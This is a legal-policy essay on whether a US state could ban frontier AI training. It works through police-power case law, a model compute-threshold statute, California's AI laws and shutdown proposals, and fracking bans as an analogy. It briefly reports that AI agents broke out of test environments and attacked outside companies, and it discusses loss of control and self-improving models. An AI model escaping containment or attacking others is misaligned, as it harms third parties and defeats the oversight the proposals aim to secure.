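# Could a US State Ban Frontier AI Training Under Its Police Power?

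## The police power and the outright ban

The police power is the general authority of an American state to make laws for the health, safety, morals and welfare of its people. States use it to license doctors, inspect restaurants and quarantine the sick, and occasionally to outlaw an entire activity. Some states have banned fracking, human reproductive cloning or the construction of new nuclear plants. The same power might let a state ban frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable AI models, which lawmakers usually define by the number of operations a developer uses. Such a ban would stop companies from training these models in the state, but it would not restrict the sale or use of AI models there.

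No state appears to have banned frontier AI training outright. Whether a state could depends largely on how courts have treated earlier prohibitions, and the leading cases concern beer, liquor, smallpox and consumer debt.

### Why a state needs no listed grant

Congress may act only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it, such as taxation, war and commerce among the states, while a state legislature may act on any subject unless some higher law forbids it. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, every power that the Constitution neither gives to the United States nor denies to the states. According to the official commentary in the Government Publishing Office's *Tenth Amendment* (2012), the amendment's drafters meant only to confirm what people already understood when they adopted the Constitution.

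The Tenth Amendment did not create the police power. The Heritage Foundation's *Reserved Powers of the States* explains that the state constitutions recognised a general legislative power, so the states needed bills of rights to limit it, while the framers of the federal Constitution at first thought a government of listed powers did not need one. Rodriguez (2024), in *Power for the People*, argues that the Tenth Amendment contains nothing meaningful about what the reserved powers are. The state constitutions supplied that content. A lawyer defending a training ban would therefore start with the state's constitution and then ask which powers federal law takes away.

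The federal government has no police power, but it can often achieve the same result through its other powers. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) lists the powers to tax, to spend and to control interstate commerce as the usual ones. Congress can also use its war power. Justia's *Federal Police Power* describes *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries*, in which a unanimous Supreme Court upheld Congress's wartime prohibition of liquor while agreeing that the United States lacks a police power. Congress could presumably ban frontier training too, so the state's authority is general but not exclusive.

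Judges have mostly declined to define the police power precisely. Chief Justice Roger Taney, in an 1847 opinion that vLex's *State Police Power* quotes, equated it with the powers of government "inherent in every sovereignty to the extent of its dominions", which is too broad to serve as a definition. The examples that Justice John Marshall Harlan collected in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) are more helpful. For safety, Kentucky had punished a man for selling oil that ignited below 130 degrees Fahrenheit, even though a federal patent covered the oil. The patent protected the invention, but the state could still control the physical product. For health, an Illinois village had closed down a fertiliser business that sickened its neighbours, despite the company's charter. For morals, Mississippi had ended a lottery whose operators had paid the state for the right to run it.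 "Welfare" is the loosest of the four words. The Court had described the power as reaching laws that increase a state's industries and add to its wealth, so a legislature could as easily invoke it to attract data centres as to restrict them.

The limits come from four sources. A state's own constitution may protect liberty or property, sometimes more strongly than the federal one does. The federal Constitution protects individual rights against the states, chiefly through the Fourteenth Amendment. A valid federal statute can displace a state law (preemption). Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule judges have drawn from Congress's power over commerce, states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has not legislated. Outside such limits, courts presume that a state law is constitutional, according to Open Casebook's *State Powers and Limits*.

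### How courts came to accept prohibition

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. Three years later, Kansas voters amended the state constitution to forbid making and selling intoxicating liquor except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, and a statute made violations a crime from May 1881. The building was worth at most $2,500 for any purpose other than brewing. Mugler kept operating without a permit, and a Kansas court fined him $100 for a sale and another $100 for making beer.

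His lawyer, George Vest, conceded before the Supreme Court that Kansas could ban making liquor for sale, and that it could ban making dynamite, which is dangerous by its nature. But he argued that the process of brewing endangers nobody, so no state could stop a citizen from making beer for his own use or for export.

Harlan's majority opinion rejected the argument about home use. Under the American system, he reasoned, the legislature decides in the first instance whether making a thing will injure the public. If Kansas judged that private brewing would cripple the wider effort against drunkenness, the courts should not override that judgment. But judges must still strike down a supposed safety law that has "no real or substantial relation" to its object, or one that plainly invades constitutional rights. Harlan also refused the brewers compensation, though later law on the taking of property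 has complicated that ruling.

Applied to AI training, Vest's argument would be that a computation in a data centre hurts no one, and that any danger comes from what people do with the finished model or from what the model does. *Mugler* answers only part of this, by letting a state stop production because of the effects of the product's use. Harlan could point to poverty, disorder and crime that he thought everyone knew about and that published statistics recorded, but the gravest harms people fear from frontier models have not happened.

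The Court in *Mugler* did not decide whether a state could ban the making of liquor for sale elsewhere, and Justice Stephen Field, writing separately, doubted that it could. The Court settled the question within a year in *Kidd v. Pearson* (1888). J. S. Kidd ran a distillery in Polk County, Iowa, under a county permit, and sold everything he made outside the state. Iowa allowed manufacture only for mechanical, medicinal, culinary and sacramental purposes, and its courts held that these exceptions did not cover exports. The Supreme Court upheld the order that closed the distillery. Justice Lucius Lamar reasoned that manufacture is the transformation of raw materials, while commerce is buying, selling and the related transport. If the intention to export turned production into interstate commerce, Congress alone would have to regulate every wheat field and mine in the country. Lamar admitted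 that Iowa's ban would reduce exports, but noted that Iowa had not tried to regulate persons, property or transactions in any other state.

A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it everywhere is in roughly the same position as Kidd, but it would not necessarily lose as he did. According to EBSCO's reference entry *Kidd v. Pearson*, the line between manufacturing and commerce is no longer valid law. Congress can now regulate production, so states no longer have exclusive authority over it. A modern court would ask whether the ban discriminates against interstate commerce or burdens it unduly. A ban that treats models for local customers exactly like models for the rest of the country would start from a fairly strong position on that test. But the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) argues that laws on the training of AI models would "invariably regulate interstate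 commerce" and are therefore especially open to challenge by the federal AI Litigation Task Force. Kidd made a similar argument, which failed in 1888 because of a distinction that courts have since dropped, so a state would need a new answer to it.

In *Mugler* and *Kidd*, nobody seriously disputed that alcohol could do harm. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jacobson v. Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (1905) is more useful when the science is disputed. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, the city's board of health ordered every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. A Massachusetts statute authorised such orders and set a five-dollar penalty for adults who refused. Henning Jacobson refused and offered to prove that vaccination was dangerous, but the trial court excluded all his evidence as immaterial.

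The Supreme Court upheld the law, with two justices dissenting. Harlan wrote that the states did not surrender the police power when they joined the Union. He reasoned that the legislature had known of the rival medical theories and had to choose between them, and that it was not the job of a court or jury to decide which method would best protect the public. He quoted with approval a New York decision which held that a legislature may act on a common belief even if science might later prove it wrong.

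For a state that wanted to act while AI researchers disagreed about the danger, this is probably the most valuable passage in the older cases, but the analogy has weak points. Massachusetts had nearly a century of mainstream medical opinion behind it, and no comparable record exists for the hazards of frontier training. Harlan also described the power as covering matters completely within a state's territory that do not "by their necessary operation affect the people of other States", and a ban on training would affect customers across the country. Morgan (1986) points out in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* that courts did not yet apply the First Amendment to the states at the time, so a developer today could raise free-speech claims that Jacobson could not. On the other hand, a company that has to halt a computation has nothing as personal at stake as Jacobson, who was defending his own body.

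National importance is a good reason for Congress to act, but it does not by itself remove a subject from the states. Under Harlan's rule in *Jacobson*, state law must yield when it conflicts with the *exercise* of a federal power or with a constitutional right. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation's online forum argues instead that threats to national security and economic stability place the regulation of frontier models "squarely and exclusively" with the national government. It counts contagions among the crises for which the founders wanted national power, yet the state won in *Jacobson*, which concerned a contagion. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the more usual sequence, in which states regulate products and services first and Congress may later set a national standard. The history of consumer protection and environmental law supports that account.

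For a period, courts were much less willing to defer. Gordon, in *Mugler v. Kansas*, reads the decision as a significant step towards substantive due process, the doctrine that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of "due process of law" limits the content of laws as well as the procedure for applying them. Harlan had announced in *Mugler* that judges would examine whether police-power laws were reasonable, and in the following decades they did so closely. In *Lochner v. New York*, decided in the same year as *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In *Adams v. Tanner* (1917) it ruled that a state may not prohibit a business that is useful and not "inherently immoral or dangerous to public welfare". That rule could have given an AI developer a strong argument against a ban, since few people would call its business useless.

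The rule did not last. Kansas had made "debt adjusting" a crime, except when lawyers did it as part of their legal practice. Debt adjusters collected regular payments from a debtor and distributed them among creditors for a fee. Skrupa, who traded as Credit Advisors, sued. He claimed that his business was useful and not inherently dangerous, so Kansas could regulate it but not abolish it. State officials answered with evidence that debt adjusters abused poor and desperate customers. A panel of federal judges ruled for Skrupa, 2 to 1.

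In *Ferguson v. Skrupa* (1963), every Supreme Court justice voted to reverse. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the social value of debt adjusting was a matter for the legislature, and that the Court had long since discarded the doctrine of *Lochner* and the philosophy of *Adams*. He refused to distinguish a "prohibitory" law from a "regulatory" one. He also accepted the law's exemption for lawyers, which suggests that a training ban could exempt, for example, certain government work without failing for that reason alone. Justice Harlan, the grandson of the justice who wrote *Mugler* and *Jacobson*, concurred on the narrower ground that the law bore a rational relation to a permissible objective. This is essentially the lenient test that courts now call rational-basis review.

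*Ferguson* is the strongest of the four precedents for a state, because it removes the objection that a ban is worse in kind than a regulation. Black explicitly limited his deference to laws on a state's internal commercial and business affairs that did not violate a specific constitutional prohibition or a valid federal law. A developer challenging a training ban would therefore gain little by arguing that the ban was foolish, and would do better to look for a right or a federal statute that it violates.

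### Statutes, nuisance suits and emergency orders

A training ban, as the term is used here, is a statute in which the legislature forbids a defined activity in advance and for everyone. In a prosecution, the court asks whether the defendant engaged in that activity. A state might try to stop frontier training with two other instruments, but each would require more of the state.

In a public-nuisance suit, the state asks a court to stop a particular activity because it injures the community. The court can act before the damage occurs, as Harlan explained in *Mugler*, but only on clear and satisfactory evidence that a nuisance exists. A state attorney general who brought such a suit against an AI company would have to prove to a judge that this company's training was dangerous. Under a statute banning the training, the legislature would already have decided that such training is dangerous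 in general.

Kansas had combined the two methods. Its statute declared every place of illegal brewing a common nuisance. In a companion case to Mugler's, against Ziebold and Hagelin's brewery, the state therefore had to prove only that illegal brewing went on there. Field dissented on this point, objecting that the legislature had decided the case in advance and that officers would have to destroy bottles and glasses that had many lawful uses. The remedy for a harmful use of a building, he wrote, is to stop the use. A legislature that wrote a training ban might still take his advice, because the chips in a data centre can do much besides frontier training.

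An emergency order comes from an official or board that finds a present danger and acts under authority granted beforehand. The Cambridge vaccination order was one, and Harlan relied on the fact that smallpox was already in the city and increasing. He warned that courts could intervene if such an order went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. A governor who halted training runs by emergency order would normally need both a statute that allowed it and an emergency that met the statute's terms. Kansas did not need an emergency to close its breweries in 1881 or to abolish debt adjusting, because it did both by statute.

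Cities are in a weaker position than states. A state holds the police power in its own right, whereas a city or a board of health holds only the share the state gives it. The Illinois village that closed the fertiliser works acted under authority from the state legislature, and so did the Cambridge board. A city council that banned frontier training would have to show that state law allowed the ban, and the legislature could generally overrule it. Local bodies also face the same outer limit as legislatures. In the passage that the Curry TB Center's *Jacobson vs Massachusetts* (2023) reproduces, Harlan applied the bar on "arbitrary and oppressive" action to both.

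### The argument in seven premises

The case for a training ban can now be set out step by step. It needs all seven of these premises.

1. **The state has the power.** Its constitution gives the legislature general authority over health, safety, morals and welfare, and that authority extends to prohibition.
2. **The banned conduct occurs in the state, and the legislature can define it.** Kidd's distillery stood in one Iowa county. A developer may spread a single training run over data centres in several states, so the statute has to identify the part that it forbids.
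3. **The conduct is hazardous.** The state needs some account of how training, or what follows from it, could injure people.
4. **The ban passes the applicable test.** For ordinary economic legislation this is rational-basis review, under which a law stands if a legislature could reasonably think that it serves a legitimate interest.
5. **No right calls for a stricter test.** If a court treated training as protected speech, for example, the ban would not fail automatically, but the state would have to justify it under heightened scrutiny.
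6. **The interest is the state's to pursue.** A state may plainly protect its own residents. A legislature that claimed to be protecting all of humanity would invite the objection that this is somebody else's job.
7. **No federal law displaces the ban.** Both preemption by statute and the dormant Commerce Clause belong here. The federal government's 2026 National AI Framework, as the law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* reports, treats AI development as "inherently interstate" and leaves states less room to regulate it than to regulate AI use.

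If all seven hold, a state may forbid frontier training within its borders.

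## What a state training ban would forbid, and how close states have come

A training ban has to forbid something that happens inside the state and define it clearly enough for a company to know when it is breaking the law. Frontier training makes both harder, because one run can use chips in several states at once while the engineers running it work in another.

### What happens inside the state

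An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in a very large collection, and the developer's software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts an existing model to a particular job.

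Nearly all of the physical activity in training is arithmetic on specialised chips in data centres. Lawmakers measure it in operations, which are single steps such as additions or multiplications. The usual legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 100,000 chips reach that number in about 29 days. An inspector could roughly estimate the total from the number of chips in a data centre, how heavily they were used and for how long.

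The staff are far fewer, and they need not be near the chips. Engineers can use a network connection to write the code, start the run, watch it for faults and decide when to stop it. A state could base its ban on the location of the chips, the staff or the company's headquarters. Each choice covers different companies and raises different constitutional objections.

### A model statute

The hypothetical statute below attaches the ban to the chips.

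1. No person may perform in this state any part of a covered training run.
2. A covered training run is one that uses more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in total, wherever the developer performs them. The total includes pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and the operations already spent on any earlier model from which the run starts. The state's AI safety agency reviews the figure each year and may change it by rule.
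3. The ban lasts until the agency finds, on published evidence and after a public hearing, that developers can train covered models without a serious risk of mass casualties or of losing control of the models. Anyone affected may ask a court to review the agency's decision.
4. The attorney general may seek a court order to stop a violation and a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day it lasts. A person who knowingly violates the ban commits a felony. The state may not seize or destroy chips.
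5. The ban does not apply to the sale or use of existing models, to further training that adds less than 10²⁴ operations a year to an existing model, or to training that the federal government performs or commissions.

The threshold comes from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the bill, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The third clause makes the law a conditional moratorium, modeled on state laws that bar new nuclear plants until officials make a specified finding. If the agency never makes the finding, the ban continues, so the right to go to court matters a good deal to developers. The rule against seizing chips follows Justice Field's advice in *Mugler*. The federal exemption is included because states generally cannot regulate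 the federal government's own operations, and a ban that tried to would give its opponents an easy argument.

### One run in four states

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold, and divides it equally among data centres in four states, so that each hosts 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each state banned only runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations on its own territory, the company would break no law. Three states would be enough, since each would host exactly 10²⁶ operations, which does not exceed the threshold.

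A state could respond by counting and punishing the whole run. It would then be penalising a company for 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations in three other states, where the work might be legal. Iowa's ban in *Kidd* avoided this problem, which counted in the state's favour.

The model statute takes a middle course, using the size of the whole run to decide which runs are covered but forbidding only the share performed inside the state. The company in the example must move its 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations out of the state. The other three states decide whether it may perform them there.

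A developer could reasonably object that the same 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations would be lawful if they stood alone, so the legality of the local work depends on what the company does elsewhere. The state's best reply is probably that any danger comes from the finished model, and that a quarter of the computation for that model is done locally. The state would also have trouble proving a violation, because its inspectors could examine only the local data centre and would need the company's records to learn that the rest of the run existed. A real statute would therefore need to require developers to report the planned size of a run before it starts.

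Lowering the threshold would make splitting a run across states harder. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. At that threshold, each state's quarter of the run would be 7.5 times the limit, and the company would need 31 states to stay below it in each. But a threshold ten times lower would also cover smaller models that few people consider a catastrophic danger.

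### Staff, fine-tuning and a number that ages

California's version of the model statute would not cover a company that kept its engineers in San Francisco and rented its chips in Texas. This is a serious gap because the state's importance lies as much in its people as in its data centres. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, calls the state the epicentre of global AI innovation.

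The legislature could close the gap by forbidding anyone in California to direct a covered run elsewhere, since giving instructions from San Francisco is conduct in the state. However, the computation would take place in Texas, which might welcome it. The forbidden act would consist mostly of writing and sending code, which would give the developer a better free-speech argument. Engineers can also move to another state more easily than a data centre can. The model statute does not apply to people in California who direct runs elsewhere, so it covers much less of the industry.

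The model statute counts pretraining and later training together. Otherwise, a developer could stop pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and use another 5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, reaching a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶ without either stage crossing the 10²⁶ threshold. Without an exception, though, this rule would make it a crime for a hospital to buy a large model already trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and fine-tune it for a few hours on medical notes. The exemption for small additions allows this kind of fine-tuning, and the annual limit stops a developer from chaining many small additions together. The federal bill is stricter and, according to The Standard, would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during its pause.

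Even a well-drafted compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose a worrying level of capability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. In two years, a developer could reach the same capability with 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the ban.

Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep the definitions current. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but amendments removed that power. The federal bill would let the head of a new department adjust the figure annually. The model statute copies the federal approach because an agency can act faster than a legislature, although this would also let the agency expand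 what counts as a crime by issuing a rule.

A threshold can also be set in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate federal bill, covers systems whose training costs more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But as computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the threshold, measured in operations, rises while the number needed for a given capability falls. The bill also applies only to systems offered to others, and only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A training ban could not use this revenue test, because its purpose is to stop a model from being created, before anyone sells it.

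### What California, New York and Illinois require

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a shutdown mechanism into their models, and would have clarified their liability for harm. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise based on transparency instead of regulatory control.

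The bill that the Assembly committee analysed in September 2025 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model they release. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The bill also protects employees who report dangers.

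None of this limits how large a model a company may train. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures. A developer could plan a run of 10²⁷ operations, publish an honest account of the risks and go ahead. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is modest for companies of this size. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, describes the law in force since January 2026 as largely about public reporting.

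SB 53 would still be useful to a state that wanted to go further. It defines frontier training in law, and it requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. It also preempts local regulation of frontier models, so a Californian city probably could not pass its own training ban.

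New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose transparency, reporting or audit duties on developers. CalMatters describes both laws as similar to California's. None of the three states forbids companies from training frontier models.

### California's report of November 2026

California moved closer to restricting development itself in the autumn of 2026. After AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger laws. In response, the Government Operations Agency produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts.

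Its most publicised proposal is an emergency shutdown power. Officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once and stay in force during court review, though the company could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The power would apply when a company had refused to contain the problem itself, according to CalMatters' coverage of the report's release.

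The proposal covers training as well as finished products. Companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language article in the newspaper Al Bayan, those plans would include halting training runs. A shutdown order would still differ from a training ban in almost every way that matters to a court. Officials would issue the order against one company, based on evidence about one model, and it would last only as long as the emergency. Under the model statute, the legislature would stop every covered training run before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

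The proposal on recursive self-improvement comes closer to a ban. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. The report recommends giving the state power to cap the development and use of such methods. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI research. Such a cap would preemptively restrict a way of building AI because of what might follow.

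However, officials could set the cap high or never set one. The cap would also measure something different from the size of a training run. A company whose human researchers planned a run of 10²⁷ operations might stay well under it, while a small project that AI systems ran by themselves might not. A state worried about both large training runs and AI-run projects would need a separate limit for each.

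The recommendations are not binding, and UA.News reports that California currently has no power to order such shutdowns. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The two-year session, however, ended on 30 November and every pending bill lapsed with it, the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Members could introduce new bills from 7 December, but after a short organising meeting that day they would be in recess until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has said he wants to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

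The most relevant proposal is Senator Josh Becker's, which CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) calls a first-of-its-kind bill for "pacing" AI development. CalMatters does not give the bill's terms, which could range from a notice period before large training runs to something close to a conditional moratorium. It also reports that Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom planned an executive order that would let agencies begin preparing for the new laws, which could save time but would not give agencies the powers that the legislation would grant.

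### A ballot initiative that names the police power

*California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), an amended text for initiative 25-0034, states that the measure "exercises California's police power to protect residents from harm". A state can use its police power without reciting it. The reference to residents is more useful because it limits the stated purpose to protecting people whom California may plainly protect. The text also states that the measure takes no private property, and it acknowledges constitutional limits on the burdens it can impose.

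Coverage under the initiative depends on where a company's staff work, which the model statute avoids. A company is covered only if its main frontier research site is in California or at least 100 people in the state work primarily on frontier AI. It must also control a system above a set level of capability and meet two of six tests of scale, one of which is training with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text excludes activity wholly outside California only if the activity has no material connection to users, facilities or personnel in the state. A training run in Texas directed by engineers in San Francisco would have such a connection.

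Covered companies would answer to a seven-member commission rather than face a ban. The Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission could delay increases in a system's capabilities in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Until it wrote its own rules, the commission could issue an emergency order only with substantial evidence of a specified harm, for example that an AI system had caused ten deaths or was about to. Fines could reach 20 percent of a company's California revenue, and some wilful violations would carry two to six years in prison.

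Oldham's interim rules also show how hard it is to replace a count of operations with a measure of ability. A system would qualify as frontier if it used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, passed three of five listed kinds of professional examination at the level California requires for a licence, or worked by itself for more than 48 hours on complex tasks. The last two tests would catch an efficient model that an operations threshold alone missed, but a developer can apply them only after training the model. A separate rule treats a gain of at least 20 percent on any of four named benchmarks as an increase in capability. A system that already scores above about 83 percent cannot improve its score by 20 percent. Leading models had passed that mark on these benchmarks before Oldham filed the text, so the rule would have been nearly useless for the strongest systems.

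The Legislative Analyst's review of the measure, dated 20 January 2026, comes before a proponent gathers signatures, so it does not show that the measure reached the ballot. Nothing in the coverage of California's AI laws after the November election indicates that it qualified or passed.

### The federal bill as a drafting model

The most developed text for an outright prohibition is a federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. The Act would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, and it defines the two differently.

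The pause uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The model statute's condition is considerably harder to meet because it requires a finding that developers can train these models safely. A government can hire staff and issue rules itself, but nobody can guarantee that the evidence for such a finding will ever exist. A state that mainly wanted time to build an agency could copy the federal condition, which would make it easier to describe its law as temporary.

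The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) defines a banned system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Standard describes the first criterion more narrowly, as surpassing human abilities across *most* fields. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reported an earlier summary, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

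These differences in wording matter a great deal in practice. A company might plausibly claim to have built a model that matches competent professionals in many fields long before it built anything that most people would call superintelligence. A capability definition also gives developers little guidance in advance, because a company can calculate the operations in a planned run before it starts but can only predict what the resulting model will be able to do. The model statute uses operations for this reason, and it would probably face fewer court challenges for vagueness.

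Under the bill, individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and also lists a "corporate death penalty", the forced dissolution of a company. A state could copy the prison terms, as Kansas made brewing a crime, but it could dissolve only companies it had chartered. Many large American companies have Delaware charters, so California could bar them from doing business in the state but could not dissolve them.

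Both versions of the bill went to committee, and they will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. No state legislature appears to have received an equivalent bill by early December 2026. News coverage of proposals to ban superintelligence concerns the federal bill, and California, the most likely place for a state version, had no bills pending in the first days of that month. That could change quickly. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may act on technology sooner than Congress.

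## Fracking bans: health evidence and the owners' claims

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid and solids such as sand into deep rock at high pressure to crack it and release oil or gas. Companies use it mainly in shale, tight sands and coal seams, according to the American Public Health Association's *The Environmental and Occupational Health Impacts of High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014).

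Like frontier training, fracking was a fast-growing industrial method with large profits and disputed risks when states began to ban it. Four of the bans differ in form and rationale.

| State | Date | Legal form | Stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | May 2012 | Statute | Possible contamination of drinking water | Still in the 2025–2026 statutes |
| New York | Decision in December 2014, findings in 2015, statute in April 2020 | Agency decision, later a statute | Unresolved risks to public health | In force and since extended |
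| Maryland | April 2017 | Statute replacing a temporary bar on permits | Doubt that regulation could make fracking safe | Still in the code after the 2024 session |
| Washington | May 2019 | Statute | Supporters cited water and climate | Apparently still in force |

Vermont gave up the least by banning fracking, because it had no proven oil or gas reserves at the time, according to Ballotpedia's *Historical Vermont fracking information, 2000-2015*. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to hydraulic fracturing wells* forbids anyone in the state to frack or to collect, store or treat fracking wastewater. In the act's findings, the legislature wrote that it should repeal the ban once companies can frack without any risk of contaminating groundwater. That condition is harder to meet than the model statute's, which requires only that there be no *serious* risk, but it is legally weaker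 because no legislature can oblige a later one to repeal anything. The state's natural resources agency had to report by January 2016 on whether to lift the ban, and the General Assembly still lists the ban in its online statutes.

Washington also had almost no oil or gas production when it banned fracking. A state with no frontier data centres would likewise lose little by banning frontier training, but the ban would stop no training. Nobody with money at stake would have much reason to challenge it, so it would show little about what courts accept.

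Maryland had gas to lose from a ban, because its western counties lie over the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing formation that runs from New York to Tennessee. The Associated Press (2017) called Maryland the first state with gas reserves whose legislature voted for a ban. According to the Maryland General Assembly's *Oil and Natural Gas* (2017), the earlier law had only barred permits until a set date and told the environment department to write regulations in the meantime. Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican, then announced that he no longer believed regulation could make fracking safe. The ban passed the House 97 to 40 and the Senate 35 to 10, according to DeSmog's *Maryland Passes Ban Bill, Will Become Third State to Block Fracking* (2017).

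Supporters of fracking argued that it could have brought jobs to western Maryland, CBS News reported in *Maryland Governor Signs Bill To Ban Fracking*. The Maryland General Assembly's fiscal analysts also warned that Allegany and Garrett counties might lose tax revenue. But no company was fracking in the state when Governor Hogan signed the bill, so the ban did not shut down any working wells. The Maryland Code's *Hydraulic fracturing prohibited* sets no condition for ending the ban.

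### How New York made uncertainty a reason to refuse

New York expected fracking to become a large industry. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015) projects, based on industry figures, applications for 1,700 to 2,500 wells in a peak year and development lasting 30 years. The department began its review in 2008, and an executive order kept it from permitting high-volume fracking until it finished the review, so the state had a moratorium for years before it had a ban.

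The department first proposed rules that would keep wells away from the watersheds that supply New York City and Syracuse, require a third layer of cemented casing in most wells, and make companies disclose their chemicals. In September 2012 it asked the state's Department of Health whether these measures would protect the public.

Health officials read the scientific literature, consulted outside experts, and made field visits and held discussions with authorities in nearly every state where companies were fracking, according to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014). They identified seven ways in which fracking might harm people:

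- air pollution from dust, diesel exhaust and organic chemicals
- climate change from escaping methane
- methane or fracking chemicals seeping into drinking water
- spills on the surface
- badly treated wastewater
- earthquakes
- strain on communities from traffic, noise, and demand for housing and medical care

The officials reported significant uncertainty about which health problems fracking might cause, how likely those problems were, and whether protective measures would work. They did not claim to have proved that fracking made people ill, and they expected the research to take years. Howard Zucker, the acting health commissioner, said it would be reckless to proceed before it was finished, and that he would not let his own family live in a community with fracking.

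Uncertainty alone does not justify a ban, since a government could also regulate, run a trial or wait for complaints. New York put the burden of proof on fracking companies, so it could ban fracking without showing that they were causing harm, as long as nobody could yet rule harm out. Its health department advised that fracking should not go ahead "until the science provides sufficient information to determine the level of risk" and to show whether the state could manage it.

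The environmental department also weighed fracking's risks against its economic benefits. As studies accumulated, it considered larger buffer zones and more areas closed to drilling. Each restriction would raise the industry's costs or reduce the gas it could reach, so the expected economic benefit fell. The department still doubted that the remaining wells would be safe, because its existing controls were untested on sites with many wells. Joseph Martens, the environmental commissioner, concluded that the risks substantially outweighed any potential economic benefit.

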